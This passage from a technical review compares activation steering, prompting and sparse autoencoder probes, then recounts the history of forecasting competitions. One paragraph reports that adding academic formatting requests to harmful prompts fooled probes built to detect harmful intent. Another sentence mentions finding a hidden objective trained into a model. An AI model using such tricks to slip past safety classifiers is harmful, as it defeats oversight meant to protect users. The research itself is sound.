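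These errors often leave the total unchanged. In three of the four printed failures, the judge also gave 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so the total would be 0 whatever the concept rating. Only the horse reply would have earned points with a correct concept rating. The errors may still affect some methods more than others, because a prompt usually makes the model name the concept outright, while steering with a latent often produces related words, which a judge is more likely to miss.

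### Cleaning up the difference of means

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, published in October, use texts about other concepts to remove unwanted style and topic from the difference of means. Their method still adds one vector at one layer, and it needs no training. For the concept of apple trees, it works like this:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a grand mean, $\mu_G$.
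2. Subtract the grand mean from the apple-tree average to get a displacement, $\delta$.
3. For each concept $c$, compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, the average of $(h - \mu_G)(h - \mu_G)^\top$ over its texts. It is large along directions where the concept's activations lie far from the grand mean.
4. Subtract the other concepts' scatter from that of apple trees, $A = S_{\text{apple}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$, where $r$ sets how heavily the others count. Find the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A$, the perpendicular directions along which apple trees exceed the other concepts most.
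5. Keep only the part of $\delta$ that lies within those $k$ directions, and use it as the steering vector.

Suppose there are two coordinates, one that tracks apple trees and one that tracks formal prose. The apple-tree texts have a displacement of (2, 1) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The other concepts have an average scatter of 1 along the first coordinate and 5.5 along the second, with no link between the two. With $r = 1$,

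$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & -3.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector of $A$ points along (4, 1). Filtering the original displacement raises its ratio of apple trees to formal prose from 2:1 to 4:1.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on 50 AxBench concepts and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It beat the ordinary difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points. On the larger Gemma model, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means. Prompting still scored higher on all three models, between 0.97 and 1.05.

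About half of the gain doesn't require scatter matrices. When Xenos and colleagues used the displacement from the grand mean without any filtering, it scored only 0.17 to 0.19 points below the full method. That displacement is still a difference of two averages, but with a better reference point. This reference point may help so much because it avoids the style gap between GPT-4o-mini's texts and Gemma's. The grand mean consists almost entirely of texts about other concepts, and if GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, most of the gap cancels out.

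The filter does seem to help with unwanted topics. In a smaller test on ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The unfiltered displacement from the grand mean lost 46% of its score, while the filtered vector lost 12%.

The difference of means got less tuning because its only setting is strength, whereas the new method also has $k$ and $r$. Xenos and colleagues set these separately for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and the settings they list for AxBench include six values of $k$ and fourteen of $r$. With ten instructions per concept, the best of so many combinations will tend to look better than it is. However, the new method still scored 0.70 on Gemma with one fixed setting for all concepts, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means, so extra tuning explains only part of the lead. More tuning might not have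 helped the ordinary difference of means. For 16 of the 50 concepts on Llama, the selected strength was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because no strength worked.

Human ratings support the ranking. Twenty-three people rated 296 replies without knowing which method had produced them. The new method scored 1.01 with both the human raters and the automatic judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and no other method scored above 0.66 with either. The raters and the judge ranked all five methods in the same order. But the raters gave higher fluency scores than the judge did, and most replies had only one rater. The study covered ten concepts and did not include prompting.

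The gain also holds on other tasks, although it is smaller in relative terms. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma's score for true and informative answers was 84.8 with the difference of means and 92.2 with the new method. The new method also led in tests of personality traits and emotions on all three models. It beat prompting in these three domains as well, but the prompt was a short, untuned instruction. With that prompt, Gemma scored 71.9 on TruthfulQA, below the unsteered model's 79.5.

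Steering may have an advantage in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the new method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With the difference of means, it fell from 36% to 10%.

### A trained flow and a random projection

The methods so far use a fixed direction for each concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, instead train a network that reads a description of the concept and computes a separate change for every token. It applies the change in $N$ small steps,

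$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

where $v$ is the network's output for the current activation $h_k$, the time $t_k = kT/N$ and the concept $c$. The total time $T$ plays the part of the steering strength. If $v$ were the same for every activation and time, this would reduce to adding a steering vector.

With three steps and the same $T$ for every concept, the method scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma model for concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. The lead is large on the smaller model but only 0.022 points on the larger one, from a sample of 100 concepts. That is less than the margin of the 95% confidence interval on the smaller model, which is about 0.05 in each direction. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers, and the samples of unseen concepts differ because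 Wu and colleagues had not released their list.

This method is elaborate. Its network has 97.6 million trained parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, and it learned from about 16,000 concepts, whereas the difference of means needs examples of only the one concept. On the smaller model, the network scored below prompting when Jin and colleagues trained it on about 1,900 concepts and above prompting when they trained it on about 5,500. They didn't rerun or retune the difference of means, and they tested only on AxBench, so whether the gain extends to tasks such as truthfulness is unknown.

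*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difference of means but computes it in a different space. The method multiplies each activation by a large random matrix and shrinks the negative results, for instance by half. It then takes the difference of means, adds it to the transformed activation and undoes the transformation. Shrinking the negative values makes the averages depend on how spread out the values are. If one class has the values −2 and 2 and the other −1 and 1, both average 0, so the difference of means is zero. After halving the negative values, the averages are 0.5 and 0.25.

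The test covered six behaviours, such as sycophancy, with 50 multiple-choice questions for each. The method beat both the difference of means and an SAE method in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the size of the gain depended on the direction of steering. In steering against a behaviour, the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour was 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the difference of means. In steering towards it, both methods averaged 0.62, because one large loss cancelled five small wins. Each method had only two strengths to choose from in each direction, and a strength of 2 isn't necessarily equivalent in two different spaces, so neither method was carefully tuned.

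The evidence on truthfulness is weak. Pham and colleagues used 81 TruthfulQA questions and computed the vector from half of them. That left about 40 for testing, so one question is worth 2.5 points, and most of the gains over the older method were around 2 points. They did not test on AxBench or compare their method with prompting.

### What remains of AxBench's ranking

Prompting still beats every method here that adds a fixed vector, at least for bringing a topic into a reply. The only method that beat prompting had to be trained on thousands of concepts, and its lead on the larger model is too small to be conclusive. AxBench's result doesn't extend to every kind of steering, since the filtered vectors beat a short prompt on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

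AxBench's low score for the difference of means also holds up, as does its finding that more elaborate methods can do much better. The simple method matches the sophisticated ones in detection but not in steering. However, some of its weakness in steering came from a poor choice of reference texts, and a better average fixes that with almost no extra work.

SAEs steer worse than the difference of means on AxBench's task, which starts with a concept and then looks for a latent that matches it. AxBench may even have made SAEs look more effective than they are, because it doesn't report a score for a model without steering. Xenos and colleagues found that unsteered models scored 0.15 to 0.17, about the same as the 0.165 for SAEs in AxBench, though they used a different judge and fewer concepts.

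It is not yet clear whether SAE latents selected because they steer well can beat the difference of means. Filtered SAEs have higher scores than the difference of means had in AxBench, but no one has tested the two on the same concepts with the same judge. The Stack Exchange posts that Jørgensen and Hansen used to label their latents already provide the data for such a test, since the posts with and without each tag would also give a difference of means for that tag.

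## Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent brought SAEs within 0.025 of the difference of means in AxBench's detection task. But AxBench gave every method 144 clean, balanced examples per concept, and counting words was nearly enough to do well, so the task was a poor test of what SAEs might add. If SAEs make better probes, the advantage should appear where ordinary probes struggle.

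Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* When an ordinary probe has few training examples, many directions fit the labels, some only because of accidents in the training set. Suppose a researcher wants to pick out basketball players from a list of athletes' names, and most of the basketball players in the training set happen to be recent. A direction for recent people would fit the labels almost as well as a direction for basketball. If the SAE has a basketball latent, a probe restricted to a few latents might use that one instead of relying on recency. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most when data are scarce, when one class is rare, when some labels are wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data.

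### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some labels record whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet sounds happy. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each prompt, they recorded the activation of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token in layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

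Their SAE probe works in three steps:

1. Pass every training activation through the SAE's encoder to get the values of the latents.
2. For each latent, subtract its average value on negative examples from its average on positive ones, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences in either direction.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those latents, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

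The second step computes a difference of means on latents instead of activations. The SAE probe was compared with five methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues measure what SAE probes add with a test they call the quiver of arrows. A researcher trains the five ordinary methods and picks the one with the highest AUROC on held-out validation data. The researcher then adds SAE probes to the options, picks again, and compares the two choices on separate test data. The extra option can make the result worse. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the researcher switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 AUROC on the test data.

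With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, since an ordinary probe already does well when data are plentiful. The table shows the results under the harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
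|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of labels flipped | Against logistic regression | No better on average |
| Distribution shift | Altered test prompts, 8 datasets | Against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions, flipped labels and altered prompts, needed a direct comparison because they break the quiver test's assumption that the validation data resemble the test data. In the harder settings, SAE probes had the best validation score on as many as 40 datasets, so they did have opportunities to help in the quiver test.

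A method could be excellent on a few of the 113 datasets without raising the average much. The quiver test accounts for this because it would select the SAE probe on those few datasets based on its good validation scores. But with only ten examples in total, validation scores are too noisy to identify the better method, so the test is less informative about the smallest datasets.

The test collection seems sound. It is now part of SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, and Chanin (2026) audited that suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* When he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, the results on these 113 datasets varied by only about 0.2%, and he judged this the most reliable of the measures he tested. It still separated variants of a single SAE design poorly. Similarly, when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and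 2024, the newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was much smaller than the spread between SAEs.

### A latent that responds only to English

In one of the eight shifted datasets, the task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The training sentences are in English and the test sentences are in French. The SAE has a latent for mentions of living rooms, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but only 0.64 on the French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

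The hypothesis was that a sensible latent would keep the probe from relying on accidental correlations in the training data. A person reading this latent's label would have picked it, but it covers only part of the concept. Latents that correlated with the training labels by accident contributed less to the drop in performance. On three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank the top eight latents by relevance, then dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a question-answering task, far less than the shift had lowered it. The third task seemed to need all eight latents.

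Other latents do carry over between languages. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text about the bridge in several languages, and Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes work better on translated text than ordinary probes do.

### An advantage that shrank

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other sets. When they translated the test prompts into other languages or encoded them as strings of characters, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a probe on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation probe did slightly better. They described the work as preliminary, and they had added extra biology texts to the SAE's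 training data.

The SAE's lead on synthetic prompts depended on pooling. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. For a fair comparison, they did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations, but this operation suits latents much better. You can tell from the highest value of a basketball latent whether basketball came up anywhere in the prompt, but you learn very little from the highest value of a single coordinate, because concepts are directions that run across many coordinates.

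Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the advantage and then looked for a fairer opponent. With both sides using only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could pool over tokens and the baselines could not, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a way to pool that suits activations, an attention probe, which scores a prompt as

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}\,(h_t \cdot v)$$

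where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ is an ordinary probe direction, and the vector $q$ determines how much each token counts. If the first fraction is close to 1 for the token "basketball" and close to 0 for all the others, the probe in effect reads only that token. Training fits both vectors, so an attention probe has about twice as many parameters as logistic regression and is still a simple method. Once both sides could choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

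These percentages come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets, though the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The last is still higher than the first, so pooling may help SAE probes a little even against a strong baseline, but a difference of three datasets is too small to be sure.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a pattern throughout the project, in which SAEs showed a promising result and then lost their advantage against a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win. They once believed SAE probes were ahead on very noisy datasets, but they had been taking the higher of the two methods' test scores on each dataset, which can never lower the average, even if the added method is useless. When they chose between the methods using validation data instead, they could no longer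 tell in advance which would do better.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes with pooling and several other refinements beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. The same doubt applies to this result because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the ordinary probes used only one token.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a task with more practical importance, detecting when a chatbot user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts that included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. To test the probes under distribution shift, they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including kinds of disguise that the probes had never seen.

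An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the ordinary probe to match or beat the sparse one on familiar prompts but lose to it on shifted ones.

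The SAEs were trained on ordinary text, not conversations, so they might have lacked latents that matter in a chat. Smith and colleagues therefore finetuned them on conversations with the model, which closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE training data.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this task can't show whether SAEs would help on a problem where ordinary probes fail. It does show that SAE probes did worse on a problem that a linear probe solves almost perfectly. The ordinary probe also benefited from SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts before training either kind of probe.

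### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse SAE probe could do badly under distribution shift because it overfits when selecting latents, because 20 latents are too few, or because the SAE discards information the probe needs. Smith and colleagues isolated the last possibility by training an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe uses all the latents and has as many weights as a probe on the original activations.

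On new prompts of the familiar kind, its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the original activations. On the shifted prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the finetuned ones. A loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. The loss more likely comes from the SAE discarding some of the information about harmful intent than from overfitting to noise in the training set, which should have lowered the AUROC on familiar prompts too. The remaining information is enough for familiar prompts, but some of it probably consists of cues that stop working when the prompts change.

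Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar result. When their SAE probe did worse than a probe on raw activations, they could close the gap by also giving it a prediction based on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe on the residual alone did about as well as one on the latents. They suspected that the sparsity penalty makes latent values too small, which leaves a trace of every concept in the residual.

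On artificial activations where every feature is a direction, SAE latents still detect features less accurately than logistic regression. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used such activations in *SynthSAEBench* to exclude the possibility that a language model's concepts are not directions, and so cannot be captured by any dictionary of directions. They combined 16,384 known features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, and made some occur together or depend on one another as real concepts do. They then scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a detector's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it flags). The latents of the best SAE design reached about 0.88 on average, while logistic regression reached 0.974.

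The comparison favours the probes because they had labels for every feature, while the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small dictionary because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by blending features that often occur together, which makes each latent a worse detector. The F1 scores don't cover logistic regression on several latents, which might undo some of the blending. But they show that SAEs can perform much worse than supervised probes even when every concept is perfectly linear.

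Much of the problem seems to be the SAE's dictionary, the set of directions it learns. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes the latents in one step, with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. The search reached about 97% accuracy when it used the true dictionary of an artificial dataset, even on combinations of concepts absent from the training data. It did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's encoder when it used an SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

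Their artificial data also gave some support to the original hope for SAEs. When a model stores more concepts in an activation than the activation has coordinates, a concept can be stored as a direction and still be impossible to read reliably with a linear probe. The probe may work on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones. With up to 500 concepts, a classical method that learns its dictionary by the same slow search had an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, the classical method could no longer learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

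On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could test only familiar combinations. The classical method averaged 95.79% across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for an SAE. The SAE scored below the linear probe on seven of the eight. The classical method's 0.17-point lead over the linear probe is too small to matter in practice, but its lead over the SAE suggests that better dictionaries are possible.

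SAE developers may have missed these faults because the usual metrics don't detect them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial data in which some features were much more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near random values scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A sparse probe can therefore do fairly well even if the SAE hasn't found the model's concepts. However, one of the three random versions is only partly random, because it lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with the starting point falls to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6.

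*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that reconstruction scores can be badly misleading. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, which can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but that was 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error on the remainder by about a third for Qwen and by less than 5% for the other models tested.

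Massive activations are unlikely to explain the results on harmful intent or the 113 datasets, because both studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the dominant direction holds about 70% of the variance, the lowest share among the ten models Delisle and Tan examined. But in every model where they measured it, standard SAEs left at least 12% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, and the unexplained part could easily include information about harmful intent. A better reconstruction wouldn't necessarily recover that information, since a concept can matter a great deal to a probe while contributing very little variance.

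### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Some researchers, including Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, doubt that these experiments tested SAEs at all. In comments on the DeepMind study, Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise better even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. He thinks the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

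The basketball example shows why that claim could be false. An SAE good enough to have a latent for basketball probably also has one for recent people. If both fit the training labels, sparsity doesn't favor the right one. Smith and colleagues list this among possible explanations. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post similarly argued about the 113 datasets that if layer 20 doesn't represent a concept directly, an ordinary probe can still add up hundreds of weakly related directions, while a sparse probe can use only its few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help only slightly.

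Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. Those probes aren't sparse, and a perfect SAE would have returned the original activation, so their losses under shift are a failing of the SAE itself. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind study and the work on the 113 datasets, replied to Marks that probing was only one of his reasons for becoming less optimistic. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, and he thought successes should be easier to find if the method were really good. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research as a result.

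Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and exclude those that look irrelevant. The experiment in which o1 ranked the latents is close to this, and it helped on two of three tasks. This approach requires labels that people can trust, though not a perfect dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

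### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Someone has to name a concept before a probe can be trained to detect it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks where the concept is already named, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has named. Its main example is an earlier study, also led by Movva, of what makes people click on headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that summarise whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. They used these labels as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those generated using word sequences, topic models or a language model alone, and human raters found them more helpful.

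An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work than in probing or steering, which have no second stage to catch the error. Here, researchers can label the headlines directly for a concept found with the SAE, check whether it predicts clicks, and drop it if it doesn't.

SAEs have also exposed faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating their harmless prompts from harmful ones. An early version of the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They doubt they would have noticed this flaw with linear probes alone. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting requests that their SAE probe treated as a sign of harmlessness. Adding such requests to harmful prompts fooled that probe nearly every time, and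 also fooled the probe on raw activations. Phrases they found by inspecting the most heavily weighted coordinates of the raw activations mostly failed to fool either probe.

Inspecting single coordinates is a weak alternative for the same reason that pooling them is. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a better one. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it responded most. One of their datasets contrasts text by people with text by ChatGPT, and an SAE latent for full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 because ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop, while people's often ended in a space. The logistic regression probe responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led a researcher to the same discovery.

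They had a similar result with CoLA, a collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical, and the logistic regression probe found such sentences too. According to a majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

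Marks mentions two more cases in which simple tools did about as well as SAEs. In one, researchers had used SAE latents to stop a classifier from guessing people's professions by their gender, and deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. In the other, teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for an SAE. Marks still sees a use for SAEs in cases like the first, because some accidental patterns will be harder to delete than gendered words.

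The evidence for SAEs is therefore better for discovery than for detection, but it comes from fewer and less systematic comparisons. Subhash and Josh found that SAEs made the work considerably easier, since labels and example texts for each latent are already available online. They also expect their logistic regression trick to fail when the accidental pattern is only the second or third most important thing the probe relies on, because a single direction combines everything the probe relies on. They suggest a benchmark in which people must do many such investigations in a short time, and they think SAEs might do better there.

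## What did the M-competitions find about simple and sophisticated forecasting?

Forecasting researchers have tested simple methods against sophisticated ones on shared data since the 1970s. The simple methods were competitive for about four decades, and then the sophisticated ones began to outperform them. Much of the evidence comes from the M-competitions, a series of public tests that Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982.

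In a forecasting competition, the organisers collect time series, such as a firm's monthly sales or a country's yearly births, and hide the last stretch of each. Entrants forecast the hidden values from the earlier ones. The organisers score the forecasts against the hidden values, so a method gets no credit for fitting the earlier values closely if it predicts badly.

### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

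Much of the early argument was about two families of methods. Exponential smoothing, the simpler of the two, maintains a running estimate of a series' level, $l$, and corrects it after each new value $y_t$:

$$l_t = l_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - l_{t-1})$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If a shop expected to sell 100 umbrellas in a month but sold 110, then with $\alpha = 0.3$ its new estimate is 103, which is also its forecast for every later month. Holt's version adds a trend, and the Holt-Winters version adds seasonal effects as well.

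ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a large family of models that predict a series from its own recent values and from recent forecast errors. In one member of the family, the change from one month to the next depends on the previous change and the previous error, $\varepsilon_{t-1}$:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a procedure for choosing among the models in this family. The analyst studies each series, picks a model, fits it and checks whether the errors still contain a pattern.

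With $\phi = 0$ and $\theta = \alpha - 1$, this equation becomes exponential smoothing. An analyst using ARIMA can therefore choose exponential smoothing whenever it is the right model, so in theory ARIMA should never lose to it. But the analyst has to recognise the right model from a short and noisy series.

### A hostile reception

In 1979, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison of forecasting methods on 111 time series to the Royal Statistical Society. Simple methods did well, many of them better than ARIMA. In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman quotes from the discussion that followed. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on our ability to identify it. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that ARIMA could do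 so badly "if properly applied", and suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures.

Hyndman, a forecasting researcher, thinks Priestley's premise was wrong because real data come from processes far more complicated than any model, so there is no true model to find. Chatfield's accusation was easier to test because Makridakis could ask specialists to run the methods.

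He did so in the first M-competition. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, compared 24 methods, counting variants, on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and countries. Specialists forecast six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead, depending on the series. ARIMA took its analyst more than an hour per series, so he and the specialists behind two other methods forecast only a sample of 111. Hyndman lists the four conclusions that the organisers drew:

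1. Sophisticated methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
2. The ranking of the methods depends on how one measures error.
3. A combination of methods is more accurate, on average, than the methods it combines.
4. The accuracy of a method depends on how far ahead it forecasts.

The first conclusion is weaker than the claim that simple methods are better. A year later, *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected responses from seven outside experts and seven of the nine competition authors. In his reply, Makridakis named three methods as the best on the sample of 111 series. One was Holt's exponential smoothing, but Everette Gardner, one of the outside experts, classed the other two as sophisticated. One of those two, by Rudolf Lewandowski, usually makes a trend level off instead of extending it in a straight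 line, and was the most accurate at six or more periods ahead. Basic exponential smoothing was best at one period ahead. Gardner saw no important advantage for ARIMA anywhere.

Another commentator, Robert McLaughlin, compared 15 methods with a naive forecast on 68 monthly series. The naive forecast assumes that the next values will equal the last one, apart from seasonal effects. Only six of the 15 methods did better. The methods had beaten a cruder forecast of no change mainly because they captured seasonal effects, which even simple methods can do. David Pack, an ARIMA user, complained that such series can't separate good methods from bad ones, just as driving on flat ground can't show the difference between a Ford and a Jeep. AxBench's detection task has a similar weakness, since counting words was nearly enough to do well.

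### Armstrong's count

Scott Armstrong built an exponential smoothing system for Kodak in the early 1960s and later wondered whether any newer invention would have improved it. His *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (1984) collected 39 published comparisons of simple and sophisticated methods. The difference was negligible in 21 of them, the sophisticated methods did better in 11, and the simple ones did better in 7.

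Armstrong then discounted six of the 11 studies that favoured sophistication. Later researchers had challenged three of them, and in the other three the winning "sophisticated" method was exponential smoothing, which was available before 1960. That left five studies favouring sophistication and seven favouring simplicity. All six corrections helped the case for simplicity, and he describes no similar check on the seven studies that supported it. He also admits that his ratings of sophistication were subjective. His count is therefore better evidence that sophistication seldom made much difference than that it did harm.

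Armstrong also had evidence against Chatfield's explanation. In one study, students with modest training used ARIMA and other methods as well as experts did. In another, an automatic version of ARIMA was as accurate as expert analysts.

### Newbold's objection

Paul Newbold, who had compared methods on 106 series with Clive Granger in 1974, suggested in the 1983 commentary that the M-competition should be the last of its kind. He gave three reasons. Nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, so the results don't support statistical conclusions about series in general. All but two of the 24 methods ran without human judgement, whereas a sensible forecaster would at least plot the data. And an average over hundreds of unrelated series is little help in forecasting a particular one. Newbold wanted detailed case studies of single forecasting problems instead.

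Robert Fildes, one of the competition's authors, replied that few experiments meet the standard of random sampling. He noted that agricultural researchers don't start with "random fields" but assume that whatever isn't random about their fields matters little to the result. Fildes also thought that most forecasting should be automatic, because a firm that forecasts thousands of products every week can't study each one. Robert Carbone, another author, added that the aim was to compare methods, not forecasters. Makridakis pointed out that researchers had already tried case studies. When ARIMA did badly in one, critics blamed the analyst, as they had in 1979.

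Pack also objected that each series had only one cut-off date. Carbone and a colleague therefore made new forecasts from many points within the hidden stretches, 1,528 each for ARIMA and Carbone's own automatic method. With one cut-off date, ARIMA had an average error of 10.3% and the automatic method 9.8%. With many, ARIMA had 9.8% and the automatic method 10.2%. The differences in error were minor, as Carbone said, but the order of the two methods reversed, so a lead of half a percentage point was evidently too small to rank them.

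The later competitions support Newbold's doubts about generality. Fildes had to assume that the choice of series made little difference, but when the organisers changed the kind of series, a different kind of method won. It took further competitions to discover this, though, and case studies, each with its own method and analyst, could hardly have shown it.

### M3 and the Theta method

Makridakis and Hibon published the results of M3 in 2000. The competition used 3,003 series of 14 to 126 values each. A new method called Theta was the most accurate, with an average percentage error of 13.01. ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series, came second with 13.19, and an automatic ARIMA method scored 14.01.

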